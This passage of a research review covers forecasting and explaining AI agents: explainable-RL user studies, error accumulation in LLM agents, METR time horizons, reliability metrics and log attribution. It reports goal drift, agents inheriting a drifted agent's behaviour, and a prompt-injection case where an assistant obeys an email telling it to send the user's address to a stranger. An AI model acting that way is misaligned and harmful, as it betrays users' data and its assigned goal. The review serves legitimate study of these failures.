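| A sentence saying which route passes near dangerous objects | 18 of 21 |

The sentence did significantly better than no explanation, but its advantage over the other two was not statistically significant. People's opinions were a reasonable guide to their accuracy in this study, as 89% of those who called the explanations useful got both predictions right.

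The successful explanation gave more than a reason for one move. The system simulates the agent's route and the route the person expected, then compares how strongly rewards and penalties influence the agent along each. The explanation is therefore already a short forecast, and it also reveals a fact that stays true in later rounds, such as that blue shapes are dangerous. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also applied the method to Crafter, a more complex game, but there they compared its estimates with the agent's own and did not ask people for predictions.

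### Identifying the goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked people what an agent was trying to achieve over a whole game. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One ate dots, one ate energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, one tried to survive, and one tried to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions with each. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

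| Explanation | Goals identified correctly | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Description and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map for its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

A description of the agent's next action lets readers predict that action perfectly, so it would get full marks on the most common test. But the description barely helped people identify the agent's goal, even though they felt they understood it almost as well as the video. When people were very confident in their answers, they were right only 21% of the time with the description, compared with 60% with the video.

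The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, which was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, people's accuracy averaged about 30%. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network disagree about which objects matter for a given goal.

People may have got these scores even if they read the explanations well. One step to the left may suit all four goals, so a perfect reader who saw only the next action might not have done much better. The video shows several actions in a row and their results, which is much closer to what a forecaster needs.

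### Showing people selected moments

A policy summary is a set of examples of what an agent does in different situations. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm that chooses the examples by how much the choice of action matters. It gives each state s the score

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a),

where Q is the agent's estimate of future reward, as in VIPER. If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, this score equals VIPER's weight for the state.

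In their experiments, the algorithm simulated 50 games, kept the five highest-scoring states, and made a 40-step clip around each to show what led up to the choice and what followed. It left a gap between the states so that the clips did not overlap. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state scores higher. This keeps the summary from filling up with five nearly identical escapes from a ghost.

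Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time. Participants watched summaries of two agents, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned a bonus if they picked the better one. Among 40 people in the first experiment, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with random clips.

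The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. The best agent seemed to take more risks early on, and participants expected these risks to end its game. In the second experiment, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident, so confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they do not know what it leaves out.

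A summary also doesn't show how often its scenes occur. Someone who sees five narrow escapes cannot tell whether the agent has one in every game or five in fifty games. Because the scores come from the agent's own estimates, a poorly trained agent may miss states that a person would consider critical.

### Adding saliency maps to a summary

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of single decisions improve a summary of an agent's behavior. They divided 133 people into four groups, which saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or randomly chosen ones, with or without green saliency maps over the game. The three Pac-Man agents had learned from different rewards: the ordinary score, power pills only, or the ordinary score with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost.

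They scored each state by the gap in value between its best and second-best actions, instead of its best and worst. If four actions have values of 300, 290, 280 and 40, the original score is 260 and the new one is 10. The Atari version of the game has nine actions. Some of these overlap, and the agents largely ignored some, so the estimate for the worst action could be arbitrarily low and carry little information about the state.

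Participants first described each agent's strategy and selected the objects that mattered most to it. They then chose the better player from each pair of agents.

| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for selecting the important objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Better player chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

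The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. Participants who saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV were significantly better at selecting objects, with or without maps, and at choosing a player when there were no maps. The maps had no statistically significant benefit in either task. Participants who saw maps with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips described the agents' strategies somewhat more accurately, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers, and some complained that the green areas were hard to follow in a video.

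According to Huber and colleagues, two earlier studies also found no clear advantage of saliency maps for predicting an agent's actions. In one of them, people understood the agent better when they saw its expected reward broken down by source, such as how much it expected from each kind of object. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) therefore combined policy summaries with this reward breakdown. Towers and colleagues note that people in the 2022 study also performed poorly while feeling confident.

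### Starting the agent somewhere unfamiliar

A summary of ordinary runs cannot show states that the agent never reached. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, deliberately take the agent off its usual path:

1. Run the agent in its training environment and pause at a random point.
2. Let a second policy, the exploration policy, take over for a fixed number of steps and move the agent to a less familiar state.
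3. Give control back to the agent and record what it does.
4. Show people videos of these recordings.

The exploration policy uses only actions the agent could take, so every state it finds is reachable. Placing the agent in random states would put it in some impossible ones.

Frost and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world with four connected rooms. The agent usually reached its goal from the room where it had trained but failed from another. Three groups of ten people each watched ten clips. One group saw randomly chosen ordinary runs, one saw ordinary runs that included the states where the agent was most certain of its action, and one saw runs that continued from states the exploration policy had reached. Participants then saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and chose which of three videos showed what it did next.

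Guessing would be right 33% of the time. People who had watched random runs were right 4% of the time, those who had watched the high-certainty states 15%, and those who had watched the exploration runs, the new method, 36%. This last group did significantly better than the other two but hardly better than guessing.

The 4% is direct evidence that accurate information about familiar states can mislead people about unfamiliar ones. One of the wrong videos came from a policy that always succeeded. These participants had seen the agent start only where it usually succeeded, so many probably expected it to succeed again. Frost and colleagues observed that some participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere.

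In a second task, people predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from each of the four rooms. They were right 69% of the time after seeing exploration runs, 64% after seeing high-certainty states and 63% after seeing random runs. The differences between the groups were not significant. Each agent could succeed from only one room, so if the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, always answering "fail" would have been right about 75% of the time, more often than any group was.

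Frost and colleagues do not expect their method to help with two kinds of change. One is a new starting state that the agent could not have reached in the training environment. For example, no exploration policy run by day can bring the hospital robot to a dark corridor. The other is a change in the dynamics everywhere, such as a newly polished floor that makes the wheels slip at every step. If the dynamics change in only a few places, people still cannot predict the change itself, but they may be able to predict what the agent does after it ends up somewhere unfamiliar. The method may also work for a newly reachable state, such as one behind a removed wall, if the agent's network processes the scene much as before. The user study tested only a change of starting room.

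### Language models as readers

In an earlier study of the search-and-rescue agents, *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) had an LLM explain an agent's action and then use its explanation to predict the next one. The explanations helped most when the current action was consistent with either of two strategies, exploring every room first or clearing rubble on sight. For agents that explored first, the LLM correctly predicted 90% of next actions from the tree's decision path, 30% with no information about the agent's behaviour, and 5% from a sample of recorded actions. Without the path, it assumed that the agent would clear rubble immediately, and human participants often assumed the same.

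The LLM sometimes predicted an agent's moves correctly without understanding the agent. Some agents followed a fixed route and ignored rubble and victims. When given recorded actions, the LLM predicted 65% of these agents' next moves but never identified the reason for a move. It based its predictions on their north-south movement and ruled out moves that the edge of the map made impossible. When given the decision path, it identified the fixed strategy in 80% of cases but predicted only 40% of the next moves.

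The tree's path was also less useful just before an agent completed a short-term goal. For agents that cleared rubble on sight, the LLM then predicted only 40% of next actions from the path, compared with 75% from recorded actions. Zhang and colleagues explain that the path contains only the rules behind the current action, which often have little to do with the agent's next goal. A longer forecast would include many such points.

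### Small groups, simple games and inexperienced readers

Many of these studies are too small to compare one explanation with another. In the experiment with the coloured shapes, 18 of 21 people succeeded with the best explanation and 14 of 21 with the next best. If those are the true rates, a study would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The LLM results come from about 20 cases per condition, so a difference of 10 percentage points is two cases.

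Forecasting is also easier in these games than it would be in a hospital. Pac-Man players can see the whole maze and know what happens when a ghost catches them, while someone forecasting a hospital robot's run would often be unsure how people and objects will respond. An explanation that helps in a small maze may therefore help less elsewhere, but it could help more where people have weaker expectations of their own.

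Most participants were members of the public who spent a short time on an online task. Developers who work with an agent for months might learn to read explanations that confuse a beginner. In the study by Huber and colleagues, people with advanced AI experience chose the better player more often when they had saliency maps, but each group included only four or five such people.

None of these experiments asked people to forecast a complete run, with and without an explanation of one decision, and then compared the forecasts with what the agent did. Such a test could use the same games and ask people to predict both the agent's route and its final score. It would show directly how far ahead an explanation helps people predict.

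## How does an LLM agent's own history change what it does next?

The game-playing agents in those studies choose their moves mainly from what is on the screen. An LLM agent also reads a record of its own earlier actions. Suppose someone asks one to book the cheapest train to Lyon on Friday. The request goes into the model's context, the text it reads before producing an output. The model writes a call to a search tool, and the surrounding software runs the search and adds the call and its results to the context. The model then reads the whole context again and writes its next action. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished.

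If hₜ is the context at step t, aₜ the model's action and oₜ the tool's output, then

hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

The agent's state is its context plus anything that has changed outside it, such as a seat that is now reserved. If the agent misreads a departure time at step 3 and writes it down, the mistake is part of its input at every later step, even though the website still shows the right time. The context also keeps growing, so the agent is never in the same state twice in a run unless the software shortens it.

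### Independent errors

The simplest forecast assumes that every step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing T steps is then pᵀ, which falls to one half at T = ln 0.5 / ln p, or about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Raising single-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

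In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks can make progress seem slower than it is. The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the model never corrects itself. They present both assumptions as simplifications, and their experiments show that the first is often false.

### Planting errors in the record

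A model can fail a long task because it lacks some knowledge, because it plans badly, or because it slips while carrying out a good plan. To isolate the slips, Sinha and colleagues gave each model the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge was a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99, and the plan was a sequence of those words. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so one slip did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

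All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy fell as the run went on. It started above roughly 95.5% per turn, and if it had stayed at its starting level, fewer than half of the runs would have contained a mistake by turn 15.

The fall in accuracy could come from the length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even after a history with no mistakes, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so length alone reduces it somewhat. The more wrong answers the history contained, the further accuracy fell. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because models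 learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors.

By contrast, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to solve the task rather than continue the text. Another possible reason they give is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers when reasoning about a new one.

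Hiding old turns also helped models without reasoning, but this works only when a task does not depend on anything from much earlier. Telling models to recheck the previous total in every turn helped less. Gemma3 models improved at first and then ran out of context, while the Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors in the checks.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models tested could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, though stronger models have since replaced both. By the formula pᵀ, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

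There is weaker evidence that self-conditioning affects agents on more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks and estimate that agents kept repeating an earlier mistake in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which poses questions that require tools, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text world. But nobody planted the errors in these runs, so the repetition may have another cause. An agent may repeat a failed search because it has no better idea, and it might have done the same if its history contained no errors.

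### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

METR, an evaluation organisation, has the largest public collection of results on how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times human experts on software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agents' success rates. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate. Task length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works or how many steps it takes.

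Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, stays the same throughout. An agent with a 50% horizon of h minutes would then complete a task of t minutes with probability 2^(−t/h), which is the formula pᵀ with human minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

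People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually completed more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. They may have gone back and repaired failed parts. But pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern even if nobody repaired anything.

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The difference matters most far from the 50% horizon:

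| For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours | k = 1 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing an eight-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task it completes 99% of the time | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds |

METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He concludes that nobody knows these horizons with any confidence, although much useful work needs about that level of reliability.

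*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of this kind cannot show that the hazard falls within a task, because they compare different tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of an easy task and a 10% chance in each minute of a hard one, and half the tasks of every length are easy. The agent fails 5.5% of one-minute tasks. But its success rate on 31-minute tasks is only 1.5% lower, in relative terms, than on 30-minute tasks, because nearly all its successes at those lengths are on easy tasks. The hazard seems to fall from 5.5% to 1.5% per minute, although it stays constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

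Repeated runs of the same task help test whether the hazard is constant within each task. If it is, succeeding four times out of four on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a four-hour task with the same hazard, so the horizon for four successes should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. One long task is therefore harder than several short ones of the same total length, which suggests that the hazard rises as a task goes on.

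Zhao found no sign of a falling hazard in METR's data, and some evidence of a rising one for the strongest models. In METR's newer data, though, that evidence disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The argument also assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

Zhao tested that kind of assumption. A model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, then computed a chain in which each number depends on the one before: xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version. In 800 runs of each version, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right 697 times in the short version and 573 times in the long one. For gpt-oss-20b, tested with 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 percentage points.

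The longer lists added only 144 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the prompt, but they caused most of the loss for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. The first half of the problem didn't use the extra coefficients, yet they made it harder. So although planted errors didn't affect the Qwen3 reasoning models, Qwen3-8B did worse when the task was longer. When Zhao gave it steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, with the correct starting value, its error rate fell back to about its rate on a short task.

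These were small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But the effect does mean that a rising curve of failures has at least two possible causes. The agent may become less reliable as it works, or a longer task may be harder from its first step, and METR's data cannot separate these causes.

The horizons have grown enormously since Ord's first analysis. By May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and the exponential trend continued, but models were weaker where success depends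 on judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) estimates that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that treating the human times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A second reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold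 increases.

If an agent has a constant hazard rate and completes half of all 40-hour tasks, it suffers one fatal failure per 58 hours of human work on average. It probably makes many more mistakes than that while writing software, but repairs nearly all of them, for example when a program fails to run. METR describes a typical task of several hours as repeated debugging, in which each fix reveals new problems. On this reading, the hazard rate measures how often an agent makes a mistake that it does not repair, and we can infer little from it about how often the agent makes mistakes overall.

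### The same task eight times

An agent's output usually involves some chance, so two runs from the same request can end differently. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The benchmark simulates customer service. An LLM plays the customer, the agent has tools and rules to follow, and the final state of a database shows whether the agent succeeded. The best agents of the time, such as those built on GPT-4o, completed fewer than half the tasks, and pass^8 in the retail section was below 25%.

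To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task several times and calculates the share of possible sets of k of those runs that contain only successes. If six of eight runs succeed, pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k on a task equals the ordinary success rate to the power k if runs are independent. The formula doesn't hold for success rates averaged over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of runs. One succeeds 80% of the time on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.8⁸, about 0.17. The other always succeeds on half the tasks and 60% of the time on the rest, so its pass^8 is ½ + ½ × 0.6⁸, about 0.51.

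The second agent is much easier to forecast. A user who has seen it complete a task eight times in a row can be fairly sure it always completes that task. Eight successes by the first agent would be luck, and its chance of succeeding on the ninth run would still be 80%.

METR's data look more like the second agent. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around the GPT-5 agent's 50% horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its pass^8 is about 0.33, whereas an agent with a 50% chance on every task would have a pass^8 of 0.004. Zhao reports that across METR's models, 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. A few earlier runs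 of a particular task of that length are therefore a much better guide to whether the agent will succeed on it than the 50% horizon is.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs or in none, and compares the number of successes on each task when something about the agent changes. An average success rate can hide these changes, because an update that makes ten tasks reliable and ten others unreliable may leave the average unchanged. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench because its long dialogues also show how errors accumulate from turn to turn.

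All these measures depend on what counts as the same result. Two runs can both book the right train, one after comparing every fare and the other after taking the first result, which happened to be the cheapest. A forecast of the agent's steps would be right for only one of these runs, even though the outcome is the same. An agent that takes the first result will also probably book the wrong train on another day.

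### Drifting from the goal

Besides making a mistake in one step, such as a wrong total, an agent can take competent steps towards the wrong end. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time. Arike and colleagues tested for it by giving agents competing goals, or by having them first pursue another goal as a means to the assigned one, with contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted more when they had to keep adapting over a long run and something in the environment pushed against the goal. They also found evidence that agents rely more on repeating patterns as the context gets longer, which is close to Sinha and colleagues' explanation of self-conditioning.

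*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) revisited the question with newer models in a simulated stock market, where their goal was to maximise a hedge fund's profits. They mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, with its record in their context, they often adopted its behaviour and did not return to the assigned goal.

This is a planted-error experiment with decisions instead of sums, and it suggests a limit to the good results for reasoning models. An agent managing a portfolio can't ignore its past trades the way a model can ignore its earlier answers and redo a sum each turn, because those trades determine what it now owns. A series of trades may also look like a deliberate policy that somebody approved, and no tool returns an error message when the agent buys the wrong kind of share for its client. An agent's good conduct in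 runs it started itself is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in runs it takes over from another agent.

### Where imitation theory applies

Just as the chance that a surrogate's run ever departs from the agent's is at most Te, the chance of at least one error in T steps is at most T times the average error rate, even if errors are not independent.

The error rate in this limit is the rate after a correct history, because every step before the first error follows only correct steps. Self-conditioning affects only the steps after the first error, so it matters only in tasks that an agent can still complete after a mistake. In tasks that a single error ruins, failure comes from the length of the context and the difficulty of the steps.

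After its first error, an LLM agent faces covariate shift, as an imitation learner does when it leaves the expert's path. The model learned mostly from competent text but now has to continue a text that contains its own mistakes. The remedy is similar too, since DAgger trains a learner on states it reached itself and reinforcement learning trains a model on contexts it wrote itself. Reasoning models' robustness to planted errors fits this account, although some or all of that robustness may come from hiding their old reasoning.

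Both pᵀ and the T²e bound describe the worst case, in which the agent never undoes its first error, but an LLM agent can read an error message and try again. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting harm. It can then complete tasks of about 693 steps half the time, up from 69, not counting the extra steps that repairs take.

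Imitation theory accounts for recovery through the number u, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the original policy then takes over. But when an LLM agent repairs a mistake in the world, the mistake stays in its context, so the policy that takes over may behave differently than it would have without that mistake there. For example, cancelling a wrong ticket restores the traveller's money, but the wrong departure time is still in the text that the agent reads before it books again.

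An explanation of one step may therefore not hold if the agent reaches the same step with a different history. If the train-booking agent picks the 9:05 because it is the cheapest, that explanation may be accurate when the context contains three messages but fail when it contains three hundred, or when the agent has already bought and cancelled two tickets. A forecaster can test this as Sinha and colleagues did, by writing the misread time into the agent's context, letting the agent continue, and checking which train it books.

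## Can the step behind an LLM agent's action or failure be found in its log?

When the train-booking agent buys the wrong ticket, its developer usually has the trace, the stored log of every message, tool call and tool output. The log includes the departure time that the agent misread. The developer may want to know which earlier entry led the agent to book that train, or which step caused the task to fail. Researchers have built methods and benchmarks for both questions. They usually check the answers against labels that a person or an LLM assigned after reading the log, but these labels can be unreliable evidence of what caused the failure.

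### Comparing attributions with traces

Chaduvula and colleagues first tested attributions on a task that suits them, sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT. They altered the advertisements slightly and checked whether the attributions still ranked the words in the same order of importance. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. Stability is a modest requirement, since a wrong ranking can also be stable.

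They then collected 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent on τ-bench. They gave GPT-5 the log of each run, but not the outcome, and had it check for six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of a booking's state. It flagged state-tracking faults in 53% of the failed runs and 19% of the successful ones. The agent succeeded in 74% of the runs without a state-tracking flag and 38% of the runs with one.

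According to the paper's abstract, the fault "reduces success probability by 49%", but the runs show only an association. A difficult request could make an agent lose track of the booking and also make it fail for other reasons. The sample is also small. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but another table in the paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes, so the outcomes of at least three runs differ between the two. Fisher's exact test on the first set of counts gives p ≈ 0.03. If none of the six faults were connected with failure and the flags were independent, at least one fault would still show an association this strong about 15% of the time.

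GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool calls more often in successes (45%) than in failures (32%), perhaps because agents usually recover from such errors. In a second set of 33 web tasks, it flagged a poor choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither of the two successes. If those 15 flags were assigned to tasks at random, both successes would go unflagged 29% of the time.

Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six flags, then used SHAP to attribute its predictions to them. SHAP ranked the agent's alignment with the user's goal first and state tracking second. But the regression's inputs were six yes-or-no answers about a whole run, with no step numbers, so no attribution method could have used them to find where a run went wrong. The experiment doesn't show how well attributions would work on the agent's steps. It also doesn't show whether GPT-5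 pointed to the right steps, because Chaduvula and colleagues compared its flags with outcomes and not with errors that someone had located independently.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows how easily this kind of association can mislead. It examines a collection of attacks on agents whose designers had put the malicious instructions in a response from an online service in 85% of the tasks. The instructions also came from a service response in 85% of the successful attacks, but because the two shares are the same, the figure is not evidence of what agents are likely to obey. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading and labeling a finished log is not enough to tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it.

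### Two ways to score a log entry

Researchers can apply attribution to the log itself by treating each message, tool call or tool output as a feature. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the log to the model one entry at a time and measure how much each new entry raises the likelihood of the action the agent eventually took. For an entry cᵢ and an action a,

gain(cᵢ) = log p(a | c₁, …, cᵢ) − log p(a | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁),

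where p is the probability the model assigns to the text of the action.

In one case, a user asked an assistant to read the latest email about a project. The email contained an instruction to send the user's address to a stranger, and the assistant obeyed. That email had the highest gain of any entry. In another case, an assistant that was supposed to encourage frugality recommended a $1,000 chair. An earlier message, in which the user said an expensive laptop had paid for itself, had the highest gain. No step in that run produced an error, so a search for errors would have found nothing.

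Qian and colleagues then score the sentences within the most influential entries. A sentence scores highly if removing it makes the action less likely and if the sentence alone makes the action likely. In 94% of tests, the top sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked. However, Qian and colleagues built only eight cases, all with one model, and the annotators marked the sentences that seemed to them most likely to have mattered.

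The other common score removes one entry and leaves the rest of the log in place:

removal(cᵢ) = [log p(a | all entries) − log p(a | all entries except cᵢ)] / (number of tokens in a).

The two scores can disagree completely. Suppose the booking agent writes the wrong departure time in a note at step 3 and repeats it in a plan at step 6. The probability that it books the wrong train is 0.05 if the log contains neither entry and 0.90 if it contains at least one. For simplicity, this example treats the booking as a single token. Removing either entry alone leaves the probability at 0.90 because the other remains. Both removal scores are therefore log 0.90 − log 0.90 = 0, although removing both entries together would lower the log-probability by log(0.90/0.05) = 2.89.

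The opposite problem arises when two entries matter only together. Suppose the user supplies a discount code, and a web page at step 5 says that the code is valid only on the wrong train. The agent books that train with probability 0.90 if the log contains both entries and 0.05 otherwise.

| | Gain | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time repeated: note at step 3 | 2.89 | 0 |
| Wrong time repeated: plan at step 6 | 0 | 0 |
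| Discount: code from the user | 0 | 2.89 |
| Discount: web page at step 5 | 2.89 | 2.89 |

Gains always add up to the total change in log-probability because the intermediate terms cancel. But credit depends on the order of the entries, and an entry that matters only because of a later one gets no credit. Removal misses repeated information and counts combined effects twice. Shapley values would give each entry 1.45 in both examples, but they require many more evaluations. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes a Shapley estimator for steps that interact, validated on artificial cases with a known answer.

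Agents copy tool results into notes, plans and summaries, so their logs normally contain repetition. A model's response to an entry can depend on the entry's apparent source as well as its content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when it appeared as their own reasoning.

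Both scores are computed without rerunning the agent. The agent would probably never have written the plan at step 6 without the note at step 3, but the removal score is computed by deleting the note and keeping the plan. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that editing what the agent sees at a fixed point measures only the direct effect of that text. To measure its total effect, a tester has to go back to before the text appeared and let the run continue from there.

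Both scores also concern only the action the agent took. If deleting the note and the plan makes the wrong booking unlikely, the agent might instead book the right train, ask the user or give up. To find out which, a developer would also have to look at the probabilities of those actions, and then at what followed from them.

### Testing the scores on labelled runs

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, collected 1,351 runs, each with a label for the log entry that was the main cause of one action. They tested both scores on 1,349 of them. The table gives the share of runs in which the top-scoring entry was the labelled cause. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how often the labelled cause was the entry just before the action.

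| What the agent did | Runs | Gain | Removal | Entry just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out the user's task | 409 | 62% | 37% | 29% |
| Took an unsafe action | 531 | 34% | 54% | 36% |
| Refused for safety reasons | 409 | 15% | 70% | 50% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 54% | 38% |

Overall, gain did no better than always naming the entry just before the action, which requires no model. But it was clearly the best method when the agent was carrying out the user's task. This may be because the user's request comes early and the tool calls and results after it repeat much of what it implies, so removing the request changes little. When the labelled cause in these runs was more than one entry before the action, removal found it 12% of the time and gain found it 47% of the time.

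Both methods found the cause less often when it was further from the action. When the cause came just before the action, removal found it in 92% of runs and gain in 45%. When it was further back, removal found it in 30% and gain in 32%. The closer cases include 117 runs, all from the group in which the agent carried out the user's task, where the methods had only two entries to choose from and both were always right. In the other two groups, removal still fell from 90% to 40% with distance, and gain from 29% to 24%.

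For some unsafe actions, the labels also mark a chain of contributing entries. An attack chain contains the entries that set up the attack, such as messages that build a pretext before one asks for a password. An execution chain contains the agent's steps in carrying out the unsafe act. On average, the three entries with the highest removal scores included 77% of an execution chain but only 23% of an attack chain. A developer who relied on removal would therefore see how the agent carried out the unsafe act but often miss how the attacker had persuaded it.

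An LLM produced the labels and another LLM step reviewed them, with some human verification. Chen, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations, so their percentages measure agreement with a reasonable reading of the log. They do not report rerunning the agents without the labelled entry to see whether the action changed.

### Which error counts as decisive?

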